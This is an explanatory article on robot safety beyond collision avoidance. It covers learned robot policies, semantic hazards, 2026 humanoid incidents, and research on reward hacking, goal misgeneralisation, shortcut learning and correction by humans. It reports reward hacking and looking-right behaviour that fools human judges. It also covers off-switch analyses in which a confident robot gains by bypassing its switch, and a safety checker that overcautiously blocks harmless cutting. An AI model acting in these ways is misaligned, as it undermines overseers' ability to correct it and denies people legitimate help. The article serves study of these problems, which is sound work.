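# Robot safety beyond collision avoidance, and where human oversight helps

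## What can go wrong with a robot that hits nothing?

Robot safety is the branch of robotics that deals with the harm robots can do to people and their surroundings. For decades it dealt mostly with collisions, because most robots were industrial arms that repeated a fixed motion and could hit anyone standing in the way. Robots that learn from data and take instructions in everyday language can also do harm without touching anyone. People can prevent some of this harm, notice some as it happens and put some right afterwards. These efforts are called human oversight, and a supervisor is the person who watches a robot, answers its questions or takes over from it.

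A household robot can cause harm without bumping into anybody. Suppose an owner asks a robot with two arms, a wheeled base and a few cameras to tidy up. It lifts an open bag of rice by the wrong corner and spills the rice on the floor. It tips some leftovers into a metal bowl and microwaves it. It sweeps a strip of heart tablets off the counter into the bin along with the crumbs. Then it rolls into the next room, which the family has half emptied for painting, mistakes the dust sheets for laundry and carries on tidying.

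### From camera image to movement

A conventional factory robot follows fixed rules and gives the same result every time. Robots that learn to do many jobs act on probabilities instead, so they will need layers of safeguards before they can work right beside people, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Mint carried in 2026.

A learned policy controls such a robot. This is a program, trained on data, that turns what the robot senses into its next movement. The data often come from demonstrations in which a person repeatedly steers the robot through a task. At work, the robot repeats the same cycle. Its cameras capture an image, software identifies the objects in it, the policy uses the image and the instruction to choose the next movement, and the motors carry it out.

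Engineers build this cycle in two main ways, and *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes both. In the first, a language-model planner breaks the instruction into steps that other software carries out. Engineers give the robot a library of skills, such as moving to a named place or grabbing a named object. If the owner asks for a bottle of water from the kitchen, the language model returns a short list of calls to these skills: go to the kitchen, grab the bottle, come back.

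A vision-language-action model does not use the list. It is one large model that takes camera images and a spoken or written instruction and outputs robot movements. RT-2, an early example from Google, produces a string of tokens that stand for motor commands, much as it would produce words. OpenVLA is a model that already handled images and text and was trained further on a large stock of robot demonstrations until it generated actions. Other designs attach a separate module to a ready-made image-and-text model for smooth, continuous control.

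The planner lists its steps in words, so before the robot moves, a person or a second program can read that it is going to put the metal bowl in the microwave. A vision-language-action model doesn't have to produce a written plan, so the first sign of a bad choice may come when the arm is already moving.

Errors can enter at any stage. Kim and colleagues describe typical mistakes by a household robot's planner, such as throwing out things the owner wanted to keep, setting a hot pan on wood, or producing a plan that depends on an open drawer when the drawer is shut. The underlying models can also report objects that are not there, misjudge where things are, and give confidence levels that have little to do with how often they are right. These faults get worse under distribution shift, when a robot meets situations that differ from those it was trained on, as in the half-painted room. More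 data helps only to a point, because real-world datasets contain few disasters to learn from.

### What a distance and a force cannot express

The classical approach to robot safety relies on limits that a machine can measure. In *A Survey of Methods for Safe Human-Robot Interaction*, Lasota, Fong and Shah (2017) single out two techniques from the industrial standards. Speed and separation monitoring keeps the robot far enough from people for its current speed. Power and force limiting allows contact, but only below thresholds for discomfort or injury. ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), provides equations for speed and separation monitoring and lists peak forces and pressures on each body part for power and force limiting.

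Write *d* for the distance between robot and person and *F* for the force of any contact. Stripped of detail, the method comes to two conditions:

*d* ≥ *d*<sub>min</sub> or, where contact is allowed, *F* ≤ *F*<sub>max</sub>

The kitchen robot satisfies these conditions throughout. While the bowl sparks in the microwave, the owner may be in the garden, so *d* is large and *F* is zero. The conditions don't include the bowl's material, whether the bag is open or whose tablets are on the counter.

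Engineers can deal with many single hazards by adding conditions. For example, "keep the wine glass upright" is a limit on an angle. Kim and colleagues describe a robot carrying a hot pan from stove to counter when a child walks towards its path. Their proposed system recognises the danger of a burn and sets a keep-out zone of 1.0 metre, where 0.3 metres would be enough to avoid a collision. The robot then slows down and takes another route. A distance limit can therefore account for a hazard like this, once something has recognised it.

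Recognizing hazards is the hard part, because nobody can list them all. In *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) use the term semantic safety for the common-sense constraints involved, such as not putting a soft toy on a hot stove, not giving peanuts to a person with a nut allergy, and not pointing a knife at a human. More generally, semantic safety means avoiding harm that depends on what objects and situations mean. Geometry is not enough to identify such harm, since a strip of tablets and an empty strip have the same shape, but only the empty one belongs in the bin.

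### The humanoid kicks of 2026

Robots still hurt people through ordinary contact, and humanoid robots did so several times in 2026. In June a video spread of a G1, a humanoid made by the Chinese firm Unitree Robotics, kicking a boy in the stomach during a show in Xinjiang. He wasn't seriously injured, but his mother complained that staff were slow to react, according to NDTV's *Humanoid Robot In Clown Wig Roundhouse Kicks Child In China, Video Viral* (2026). The park paused the show, according to Chinese state media cited in East Idaho News' *You have to see this! Child kicked by robot at amusement park* (2026). Another G1 swung round towards the front row during a dance and struck a child in the face with an outstretched arm, one of several cases in Infobae's *Cinco casos en los que un robot atacó a un humano* (2026).

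A robot can also fall without hitting anything first. Lebanon24's *روبوت يستعرض مهاراته القتالية… فتُخلع ساقه أمام الجمهور!* (2026) reported that a Unitree H2-X landed badly from a sideways jump at a public show in October and lost the lower part of its right leg. Makers of humanoids told the Wall Street Journal that they knew of no serious injury or death caused by their machines. But some models now weigh nearly 200 pounds (about 90 kilograms), and a two-legged robot that loses power can fall on someone next to it.

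All of these are contact harms, which the classical method can represent. The children stood within reach of the robot's limbs. Keeping them farther away would have protected them, regardless of how the software interpreted the scene, and the organisers could have enforced that distance. Manufacturers, meanwhile, are trying to do without barriers. Agility Robotics, whose humanoids work inside a Plexiglas cage at an auto-parts factory, unveiled a new model in September designed to work close to people, according to Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026).

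A case from an electronics shop in Saratov, Russia, is less clear. A customer shoved a humanoid, which then advanced on him with kicking movements until employees stopped it. Adevărul's *Roboții umanoizi încep să creeze probleme* (2026) points out that the footage does not establish that the robot chose to attack, because a stored program, contact sensors or a remote operator could have produced the same movements. The harm still comes from contact, but the remedy would depend on the cause.

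### Action, decision and the people nearby

Kim and colleagues divide robot safety into three kinds. Action safety concerns physical execution: the robot avoids collisions, stays within its joint limits and doesn't press too hard. The kick in Xinjiang was a failure of action safety. Decision safety concerns whether the robot's behaviour is appropriate for the objects and the situation. They too use the soft toy on the hot stove as an example. Human-centred safety concerns whether people find the robot predictable, understandable and trustworthy over the long term.

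Lasota and colleagues give a good example of the human-centred kind. A factory robot uses a sharp cutting tool near people and is programmed to stop whenever someone comes too close. Nobody gets cut, but the people beside it may still spend the day under stress, which can damage their health.

The headings are useful because the remedies differ. A limit on force would not help with the toy, and a model that recognises the toy may be too slow to prevent a collision. However, the boundaries between the headings are unclear. Kim and colleagues place pouring coffee too fast under decision safety, although the fault is in the motion, so the spilled rice presumably belongs there too. The tablets could go under decision safety or human-centred safety, because the paper's summary counts respect for human intent as human-centred, while its fuller definition depends on how people perceive the robot.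 The half-painted room is better described as a cause of harm than as a kind of harm. *Modular Safety Guardrails* is also a position paper arguing for a particular design, and its headings come from that argument and earlier literature, not from a count of accidents.

The idea that a robot can harm people without contact is older than the language models. In 2017, Lasota and colleagues treated psychological safety as the counterpart of physical safety, and they found the industrial standards too narrow for robot tour guides or assistants for the elderly. *Redefining Safety in Light of Human-Robot Interaction* (2021) proposed adding cybersecurity, temporal and societal dimensions. Yet Sermanet and colleagues at Google DeepMind say that, until recently, robot safety research mostly dealt with collision avoidance and hazards close to the robot.

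Language models changed what robots could attempt by letting them take instructions in plain English. Sermanet and colleagues recall that roboticists asked in 2009 about building Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics into real machines objected that the laws "are in English – how the heck do you program that?" By 2025, engineers could write a rule in English into a model's instructions. An owner can also tell a robot to "tidy the kitchen", an order that covers objects no engineer has listed.

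Research on humanoids has been slower to change direction. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (2025), a scoping review from the University of Szeged, covers 121 peer-reviewed studies from 2021 to 2025, selected from 3,973 database records. Physical safety is the most common topic, followed by ethical and social questions. Fewer studies deal with cybersecurity and software robustness or with standards and regulation. The number of studies is growing fast. Of the 121, 50 date from 2025, up from 23 in 2024, even though the search ended in early October.

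None of the review's four domains is about what objects mean. The closest it comes to the spilled rice is CLUE-AI, a system that combines sight, sound and the robot's sense of its own body to detect events such as a dropped object. The review discusses it under cybersecurity and software robustness. The review's count is a limited measure of the whole field because the reviewers included only humanoid studies in English and had no access to unpublished company work. Sermanet and colleagues, for instance, drew many of their test scenes from videos of single-arm mobile robots, which a review of humanoids would leave out.

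### How long people have

Kim and colleagues call for safety measures throughout a robot's working life, from prevention through monitoring to recovery after an incident. This gives the people involved three roles, preventing, detecting and correcting harm, with very different amounts of time for each.

Prevention happens before the robot moves. People choose the training data, write the rules, test the robot and decide which rooms it may enter. For a serious product, this is likely to take months. International standards take longer. An ISO panel is examining what happens when a humanoid loses stability, and it expects to publish a standard by mid-2028. If the owner of the kitchen robot thinks of the risk, though, she can put the tablets in a cupboard in ten seconds.

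A supervisor has to notice an error while there is still time to prevent the harm, and how much time there is depends on the task. When a language model does the planning, the list of steps can stay on a screen until somebody has read it. A supervisor can catch the mistake with the metal bowl at any point between the plan and the press of the start button, but has perhaps a second or two to save the rice. People may not miss the tablets until the evening dose, when the bin may already be out on the street. The half-painted room is hard to catch because a robot that reports no trouble gives its supervisor little reason to look.

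The time needed for correction varies the most. Fetching the tablets out of the bin takes a minute, while retraining a policy that throws tablets away could take days or more. Stopping a movement happens in fractions of a second, which gives software the advantage. The Szeged review cites one method that detects and classifies a physical contact in under 20 milliseconds, with 99.6% accuracy, and another that predicts a humanoid's fall more than a second ahead. No person can see a danger, understand it and press a button in 20 milliseconds, but a second's warning might be enough for someone who is already watching with a hand on the button.

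The incidents of 2026 are consistent with this. In Xinjiang, the kick landed before anyone stepped in. According to Infobae, when a humanoid hanging from a hook began to flail its arms at two laboratory technicians, they turned it round and disconnected it before it did any damage. In September, Adevărul reported, citing Reuters, that a robot in China had kicked the remote control out of its developer's hand during a demonstration.

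Stopping quickly can also be the wrong response. A two-legged robot may topple when its motors lose power, and the German firm Neura Robotics has designed its 176-pound humanoid to collapse onto itself if it cannot recover its balance. Stopping can be wrong even if the robot stays upright. If a fixed rule forbids hot objects near children and only cancels the plan, the robot with the hot pan freezes in mid-movement, still holding the pan, as the child walks towards it.

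## How does a robot come to pursue the wrong goal, and can people correct it?

A supervisor who stops a robot in time prevents one accident, but if the robot's goal is wrong, it will try the same thing again. A robot's "goal" here means the result its behaviour reliably brings about, and doesn't imply that the robot wants anything. The kitchen robot that swept heart tablets into the bin could have acquired its goal in several ways. The engineers may have scored it on whether the counter was clear and forgotten about medicine. It may have practised in kitchens where every small object on the counter was rubbish. Or it may have imitated people who, by chance, only cleared the end of the counter where the tablets were later left.

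### A reward that leaves something out

In reinforcement learning, a robot learns by trial and error. Engineers write a reward function that gives its behaviour a numerical score, and training strengthens whatever behaviour raises the score. If the score omits something people care about, training does not reward the robot for protecting it.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) illustrates the problem with an imaginary robot that cleans up messes in an office. The robot might disturb its surroundings while it works (a negative side effect) or game its reward function (reward hacking). The usual example of a side effect is a knocked-over vase. Engineers could add a penalty for breaking vases, but as *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) points out, complex environments contain too many kinds of "vases" to write a penalty for each. As an example of reward hacking, *Inverse Reward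 Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) cites a vacuum cleaner that ejects the dust it has collected so that it can collect more.

A robot can come to pursue the wrong goal because its designer simplified the reward in a way that looked harmless. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) describes a household robot whose owner values a clean attic at 1, a clean bedroom at 1.5 and a clean kitchen at 3. If the designer instead gives one point per room, the robot will prefer cleaning the attic and bedroom (2 points) to cleaning the kitchen alone (1 point), although the pair is worth only 2.5 to the owner and the kitchen is worth 3. In this example, the simplified score can mislead the robot exactly when it ranks two sets of rooms in the opposite order from the true score.

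One proposed remedy is to penalise the robot for any change it makes, compared with a world in which it did nothing. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) includes a small puzzle for testing such methods, which rewards only reaching a destination, although a careless route changes the surroundings irreversibly. But a tidying robot is supposed to change things. Crumbs in the bin are as hard to put back as tablets, so the robot would be penalised equally for throwing away either, unless the penalty included some measure of what each is worth.

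### The right skills and the wrong goal

An agent trained with a correct reward function can still learn the wrong goal. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) showed this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, using software agents that played video games. In CoinRun, an agent starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right end. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent still avoided the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Going right had earned exactly as many points in training as going for the coin, and was apparently easier to learn.

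In goal misgeneralisation, an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but pursues a goal that matched the intended one only in training. Langosco and colleagues consider this potentially more dangerous than ordinary incompetence, where the agent dies or gets stuck, because a capable agent can use its skills to reach very bad situations.

Coincidences other than position can also mislead an agent. In a maze, the team rewarded an agent for reaching a yellow diagonal line, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem in 89% of 102 trials, so it had learned the colour rather than the shape. In another game, agents had to collect keys to open chests, and only the chests earned points. The agents trained on levels with twice as many chests as keys, then met levels with twice as many keys as chests. They routinely gathered all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although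 the extra keys gained them nothing.

Agents went for the coin far more reliably when just 2% of the CoinRun training levels had a randomly placed coin. The levels already varied in layout and difficulty, but that variation didn't separate the coin from the right-hand wall. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) takes this further by changing which levels the agent practises on. Standard training maximises the average score, so rare levels where the two goals diverge have little effect on training. Regret, the gap between the best possible score on a level and the agent's score, is large on those levels. In simple grid worlds, methods that select high-regret levels reduced goal misgeneralisation more than random variation did, though they didn't always find the ideal policy.

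### Copying a coincidence

A robot that learns by imitation needs no reward function, because it learns to do what a person did in the same situation. However, the recordings it learns from do not include the person's reasons. In an example from *CIVIL* (2025), a cup always stands next to a bowl while someone teaches a robot to make coffee, so the robot may learn to find the cup by looking for the bowl. It will then succeed in every training scene but miss the cup when somebody moves the bowl.

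de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, studied such errors in driving. A car's dashboard has a light that comes on when the driver brakes. A policy that sees the dashboard can predict the driver's braking almost perfectly from the light, and so learns to brake when the light is on. On the road it then fails to brake for a pedestrian, because the light stays off until somebody brakes. Covering the dashboard makes the policy drive better, even though it now has less information.

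They also pointed to an earlier experiment in a realistic driving game, which compared a policy given the car's recent path with one that wasn't. The policy with the history better predicted expert driving in recordings held out of training, with an error of 0.834 against 0.989, so choosing by prediction error would have favored it. But it drove worse, covering about 145 units of distance against 269, needing 2.94 interventions against 1.30 and having 6.49 collisions against 3.38.

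As a remedy, de Haan and colleagues trained one network that can act on many different subsets of its inputs, then found the right subset by experiment. They either let the policy drive and scored the result, or asked an expert what to do in the situations where the actions chosen from different subsets differed most. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) notes that this earlier work used simplified environments with the misleading clue added on purpose. Its own method tackles one common misleading clue, the robot's previous action, using only recordings. *GABRIL* (2025) uses a different kind of human help. It records where people look during a demonstration and trains the policy to attend to the same places.

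### Robot arms that repeat their training

Vision-language-action models learn largely from demonstrations, and recent experiments show that they also learn coincidental patterns in them. *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (Xing, Luo and colleagues, 2025) examined Open X-Embodiment, a public collection of over a million robot episodes from many separate projects. When three policies trained on it were told to put a spoon on a towel in a simulator, all three consistently went to pick up a Coke can, a task from a different part of the collection. The researchers call this shortcut learning, in which a policy relies on features irrelevant to the task, such as the background or the camera angle.

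They trace the problem to the way laboratories collect data. Each project films a few tasks from a few angles, so the angle reveals the task. Consider two projects that share no tasks and no camera angles. On a scale from 0 (the angle reveals nothing about the task) to 1 (it reveals everything), Xing and colleagues derive a link of

4 / (*C* + 4)

where *C* is the total variety of tasks and angles within the projects, measured in bits. With one task and one angle per project, *C* is 0 and the link is 1. With four equally common tasks and four equally common angles in each, combined freely, *C* is 8 and the link falls to a third.

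The team ran a similar test on a real arm. They fine-tuned π0, a widely used vision-language-action model, on one task filmed from one camera and a second task filmed from another. When they swapped the pairings, the arm tended to do the task that matched the camera, with a human-assessed shortcut score of 0.6 and a success rate of 0.2. Adding demonstrations with a third object, filmed from both cameras, lowered the shortcut score to 0 and raised the success rate to 0.75. Computer-generated views from the other camera helped less, giving a shortcut score of 0.15 and a success rate of 0.55. More variety can also reduce success. In simulation, when the team raised the number of viewpoints from 2 to 10 but gave every task its own viewpoint, success on new pairings fell to zero.

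Newer models have the same weakness. *When Vision Overrides Language* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested several models in simulated scenes they knew from training, but gave them a different, feasible task. π0.5, the successor to π0, completed the new task 13.2% of the time and the original task, which was not requested, 60.9% of the time. For OpenVLA-OFT, the figures were 0.4% and 78.6%. With no instruction at all, π0.5 still completed 51.7% of its original tasks, compared with 96.9% with instructions. *LangForce* (2026) reports an even smaller gap for another model, which scored 44.6% over 24 simulated tasks when trained only on images and 47.8% when trained with language as well. An ordinary benchmark that repeats familiar tasks in familiar scenes would reveal little about whether these models use the instruction.

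Fang and colleagues also used a real Franka arm, with 20 demonstrations of a main task in each scene and at most one of each alternative task. One scene had three identical white cups in a row, with the middle one as the usual target. The arm touched the correct cup in only two of ten trials when the instruction was for the left cup, and in three of ten when it was for the right. With so few trials, these rates are rough.

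A model may reach for the wrong place even when it has located the requested object. In *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) swapped the requested object with another one in simulation. Five of six models closed the gripper almost exclusively where the object used to be. π0.5 reached the moved object in 42 of 200 attempts, although inside the model the words naming the object were linked to its new position in the image.

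To find out why the arm went elsewhere, the researchers blocked two routes by which the instruction influences movement. One runs through the image, where the model matches the object's name to what the camera shows, and the other runs directly from the instruction to the action. Under a stricter count, the unaltered model reached the moved object 29 times in 200. Blocking the route through the image reduced this to 0, and blocking the direct route raised it to 64. The model had located the object but usually followed a learned association between the words and the old position. With the object in its usual place, the model succeeded 199 times out of 200 even without the direct route, so the conflict becomes visible only when the object is moved.

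An arm that competently finishes the old task, as π0.5 did in 60.9% of cases, fits the description of goal misgeneralisation well, although the cause is imitation, not a reward. An arm that closes its gripper on an old location is harder to classify, since it may only be repeating a movement out of habit. The difference matters to the owner who asked for something else mainly because completing the wrong task can do more damage than repeating a movement.

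Both teams offer fixes that need no new demonstrations of the neglected tasks. Fang and colleagues compare the movement a model generates from the image and instruction with the one it generates from the image alone, then exaggerate the difference. This raised success on the real arm by an average of 17.2 percentage points. Zhang and colleagues strengthen the route through the image and subtract the direct route, which raised π0.5's success with moved objects from 16.6% to 40.8%, though it still failed more than half the time.

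### Reading the reward as evidence

People can also try to correct the goal itself. A robot that takes its reward function literally has no reason to doubt it. *Inverse Reward Design* instead has the robot treat that function as evidence about what the designer wanted in the situations she had in mind.

The test world is a grid called Lavaland. A designer expects dirt and grass, so she writes a reward that sends the robot quickly to a target and keeps it off the grass. She never thinks of lava. The robot considers many possible true rewards and asks how likely the designer would have been to write this one under each:

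P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(*β* × *V*)

Here *V* is how good the resulting behaviour would be in the training world, judged by the true reward, and *β* is how competent the robot assumes the designer to be. There was no lava in training, so *V* is the same whether the true reward punishes lava or ignores it. The robot cannot tell which is right, so it keeps both as candidates. It then chooses the route that scores best under the least favourable candidate, which takes it around the lava.

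On test maps that were 5% lava, robots that inferred the designer's intent crossed lava less often than robots that obeyed the written reward. Inferring intent worked even when the robot had no lava detector and received only 50 raw measurements per square. It worked less well when software first sorted every square into dirt, grass or target, because intent is harder to infer from sorted terrain than from raw measurements.

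A kitchen robot built this way might leave the tablets alone because medicine wasn't in its training, but it might also leave every unfamiliar kind of rubbish for the same reason. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their cautious robot would avoid a pot of gold as readily as lava, and they suggest that it should ask the designer questions.

### A push as a lesson

An owner who can't rewrite a robot's reward function can still move its arm by hand. Many controllers let a person push the robot aside, then return it to its original plan. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (2021) observes that this kind of shared control doesn't change the robot's long-term behaviour. Alternatively, the robot can treat the push as information about the goal.

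Suppose a robot carries a full mug 60 centimetres above the counter and the owner presses the arm down to 20. The robot scores paths by weighing features such as height and distance from the sink. It compares the path she pushed it onto with the one it had planned, and adjusts the weights:

new weights = old weights + step size × (features of pushed path − features of planned path)

The robot then gives less weight to height and carries the mug low for the rest of the trip. *Physical Interaction as Communication* (2021) describes user studies of this approach with a seven-jointed arm. Participants spent less time and effort on corrections than with a controller that yielded without learning, and they believed the learning robot understood their preferences better.

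But people don't push precisely. If the owner also nudges the mug towards the sink, the robot may conclude that she likes it there, and she will have to push again to correct it. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* addresses a related weakness by having the robot interpret several pushes together instead of one at a time. Physical corrections require someone within reach of the arm, so a supervisor who takes over from a distance has to teach through the controls.

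### When a robot gains by waiting

A robot with a wrong goal might also interfere with correction. If it is sure that its plan is good, then by its own estimate, being switched off only prevents a good result. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses when a robot does better to leave its off switch working. In the game, the robot aims at whatever a person values but is unsure what that is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait while the person decides whether to stop it.

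A numerical example shows how this works. The kitchen robot is about to throw away a crumpled packet. With probability 0.7 the packet is rubbish and discarding it is worth +10. With probability 0.3 it holds medicine and discarding it is worth −20. Doing nothing is worth 0. If the robot acts without asking, the expected value is

0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−20) = 1

If it waits for a perfect judge, she allows the good action and stops the bad one:

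0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7

Now let the judge err at rate *e*, so that she sometimes stops a good action and sometimes allows a bad one:

0.7 × (1 − *e*) × 10 + 0.3 × *e* × (−20) = 7 − 13*e*

The robot does better by waiting than by acting as long as 7 − 13*e* is greater than 1, which means *e* must be below 6/13, or about 0.46. Waiting therefore helps even when the person judging the action is often wrong, but not when they decide at random.

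That tolerance depends on the robot's doubt. The table repeats the sum for a more confident robot and for a certain one.

| Robot's probability that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of waiting | Waiting is better while *e* is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 1 | 7 − 13*e* | 0.46 |
| 0.95 | 8.5 | 9.5 − 10.5*e* | 0.10 |
| 1.00 | 10 | 10 − 10*e* | never |

A robot that is certain its action is good gains nothing by deferring to even a perfect human judge, and if the judge might err, it has a reason to bypass her. This can be reasonable. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which should not offer the child a big red off switch. The danger is that the robot may be overconfident. Suppose it puts the probability that its action is good at 0.95 when the true figure is 0.7, and the judge errs 20% of the time.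 The robot will act at once, for an expected value of 1, when waiting for her decision would have been worth 4.4.

The example assumes that the robot's probabilities are correct and that it aims at the person's benefit. It also assumes that neither asking nor the resulting delay has any drawback. If the annoyance of each question subtracted 2 points, the limit on *e* would drop from 0.46 to 0.31. Another assumption is that stopping is harmless, which is false for a robot holding a hot pan near a child. The judge in the example errs equally often in both directions, however much is at stake, whereas *The Off-Switch Game* models a person who errs mostly when little depends on the decision. The example also includes only one decision, and the judge is the only source of information. If there were another source, the robot might gain by disabling the switch, gathering the information and then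 deciding for itself.

Later work relaxed some of the mathematical assumptions. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) covers any beliefs and any pattern of human error. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) finds that when the person is not fully rational, a robot will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain. But a robot that is more uncertain about people's wishes than the evidence warrants gets less done, and in the simulations of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues the loss grew with the number of actions to choose from. These results concern idealised decision-makers, and no one has shown that a trained vision-language-action model weighs its options this way.

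### If the true goal is not on the list

Uncertainty helps only if the robot's list of possible goals includes the right one. Bobu and colleagues make this objection in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020). Suppose the owner who pushes the mug down does it to keep steam away from a smoke detector. If the robot's features include height but not smoke detectors, it will decide that she prefers low paths everywhere. Keeping track of uncertainty doesn't prevent this, because the robot assumes that one of the goals on its list is right and only considers which one.

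The objection applies equally to the other two methods. "Inverse Reward Design" acknowledges that its method needs a candidate reward close to the true one. In the packet example, a robot that has never considered medicine assigns probability 1 to the packet being rubbish, which puts it in the bottom row of the table, where the robot doesn't wait for a person.

Bobu and colleagues propose that the robot should measure how well its best explanation fits what the person did. If no goal on its list explains the push well, the robot should learn little from it. They tested the method on a seven-jointed arm, using both demonstrations and pushes. The method can keep the robot from learning a false lesson, but it doesn't supply the missing goal, so someone still has to tell the robot about smoke detectors.

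### If the camera misleads the judge

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) replaced the written reward with human comparisons between pairs of short clips of an agent's behaviour. Their agents learned Atari games and simulated walking from feedback on less than 1% of their interactions, and about an hour of human time was enough to teach some new behaviours. But because people can judge only what they see in the clips, the method rewards behaviour that looks right, whether or not it is right.

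Suppose a simulated hand is being trained to grasp a ball, and a judge watches clips of its attempts from one camera. If the hand hovers between the camera and the ball, it can appear to be holding the ball. The judge then prefers that clip, and training reinforces the hovering. A second camera or a touch sensor would show that the hand isn't holding the ball, but only if someone had thought to install one.

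In the off-switch sum, if such a judge stops a fraction *f* of good actions and lets through a fraction *m* of bad ones, waiting for her decision is worth 7 − 7*f* − 6*m*. If she approves everything because everything looks fine, then *f* = 0 and *m* = 1, so waiting is worth 1, the same as not asking her. Training the robot on her approval makes matters worse, because it favours the actions she misjudges.

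Asking the owner more often doesn't necessarily help. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), a survey, describes a study of three robot-learning tasks in which rewards learned from human comparisons depended on the wrong features even after large numbers of comparisons. In the kitchen, if the owner checks the robot's plan through its camera and sees a strip of foil face down on the counter, she may not learn whether the strip is empty even if she approves the plan ten times.

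## Do robots recognise everyday hazards, and who writes the rules?

The owner and the robot both need to know what a strip of foil is before she can approve a plan to throw it away. Sweeping something off a counter takes much the same movement each time, but whether it does harm depends on the object, the place and the job. A robot can safely put a wooden spoon in a child's toy box, but it shouldn't put a knife there or use one on a hand, though it can use the knife on a banana. The job can matter even when the object is the same, so picking up a chainsaw makes sense for a robot demolishing a wooden structure but not for one clearing a dining table.

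These pairs come from two tests of semantic safety. Sermanet and colleagues built one at Google DeepMind, and Alt (2026) describes the other in *SayDo*.

### Generating accidents for a test

Sermanet and colleagues released the ASIMOV benchmark in March 2025. Staging thousands of accidents would be unsafe, so the team generated images of risky scenes instead. They started with frames from videos of robots and people doing everyday jobs in homes and offices. They used Google's Gemini model to suggest a change that would make each scene riskier, such as adding a small child next to the robot, and an image generator to edit the frame. They then used Gemini to write several contexts for each new image, good and bad instructions for each context, and rules against the bad instructions.

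Another part of the benchmark is based on real injuries, which a US surveillance system collects from the emergency departments of about 100 hospitals. Gemini used 338,265 cases from 2023 to write short scenes from the injured person's point of view. In one, a man slices carrots on a mandoline, and the instruction is to forget the guard. The remaining questions are dilemmas, many from science fiction.

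People then voted on whether instructions were undesirable in their context. The evaluation set has 2,273 instructions and 1,140 human labels. A model's alignment rate is the share of its answers that match the labels. Many of the picture questions could be answered from the text alone, so the team also collected 59 scenes by hand in which the picture decides the answer. One scene pairs "place paper under this" with "place finger under this".

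### Writing a constitution and checking against it

A robot constitution is a list of rules in everyday language that engineers put at the start of a model's prompt. Sermanet and colleagues assembled theirs from rules Gemini had written for individual scenes, such as one that forbids pointing a running chainsaw at a living being. In the main method, software goes through the rules one at a time and adds each one only if the list doesn't already cover it and it causes no ethical conflict.

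A language model then amends the list of rules in rounds. It generates a situation in which a rule gives the wrong result, rewrites the rule to cover that situation, and repeats this until it finds no more exceptions. For example, Asimov's First Law forbids a robot to injure a human, which would rule out life-saving surgery, so the amended version tells the robot to minimise harm. In the kitchen, the rule "throw away what is left on the counter" might be amended to exclude anything that could be medicine.

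The robot's software checks an action by prompting a model with the constitution, the camera image, the context and the proposed instruction. The model outputs true or false for whether the instruction violates the constitution, along with a reason, the relevant rule and a safer instruction. Given an instruction to leave a kitchen with the stove on, Gemini flagged a violation, cited a rule about fire and suggested turning the stove off first.

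The method can also flag safe actions as hazards. In a live demonstration, the checker correctly allowed a knife on a banana and flagged a knife on a hand. In another session, it flagged cutting the banana because a rule protected fragile items. It also blocked cutting an egg, which it classified as a living thing.

### Where the 84.3% comes from

The best constitution reached an alignment rate of 84.3%, averaged over two runs. In the ordinary run, the model answered the questions. In the reversed run, to simulate a compromised model, the prompt included an instruction to swap its notions of good and bad but still obey the constitution.

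| Rules in the prompt | Length in characters | Ordinary run | Reversed run | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 83.6% | 33.6% | 58.6% |
| Asimov's Three Laws | 370 | 85.1% | 65.1% | 75.1% |
| Nine principles by the AI company Anthropic | 559 | 86.4% | 69.8% | 78.1% |
| 32 rules generated from science fiction, amended twice | 12,545 | 85.8% | 78.9% | 82.3% |
| 128 rules generated from images, amended ten times | 297,982 | 87.7% | 80.9% | 84.3% |

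Long, specific rules mainly protect against a model whose own judgement has gone wrong, since most of the gain over having no rules comes from the reversed run. In the ordinary run, the best constitution added only 4.1 percentage points, and the comparison is slightly unfair because the model without rules had to answer a vaguer question about what is desirable. A two-line text built on the idea of a "good person", amended once, did better in the ordinary run, with 88.8%, but fell to 61.3% in the reversed one.

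Amending the rules doesn't always help, either. Ten rounds of amendment lowered the score of Asimov's laws from 75.1% to 67.7%, though five rounds raised one set of 32 generated rules from 68.7% to 80.6%. Sermanet and colleagues want people to review every constitution before use, but the winning one is about 50,000 words long, and hardly any owner would read that much.

### Recognising danger in words, pictures and video

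The successor benchmark, ASIMOV-2.0, separately measures several abilities that a single alignment rate combines. In *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025) tested general-purpose models on 319 written scenes, 287 short generated videos and 164 images. In one written scene, based on a hospital report, a three-year-old has a pill from his grandmother's pill case in his mouth.

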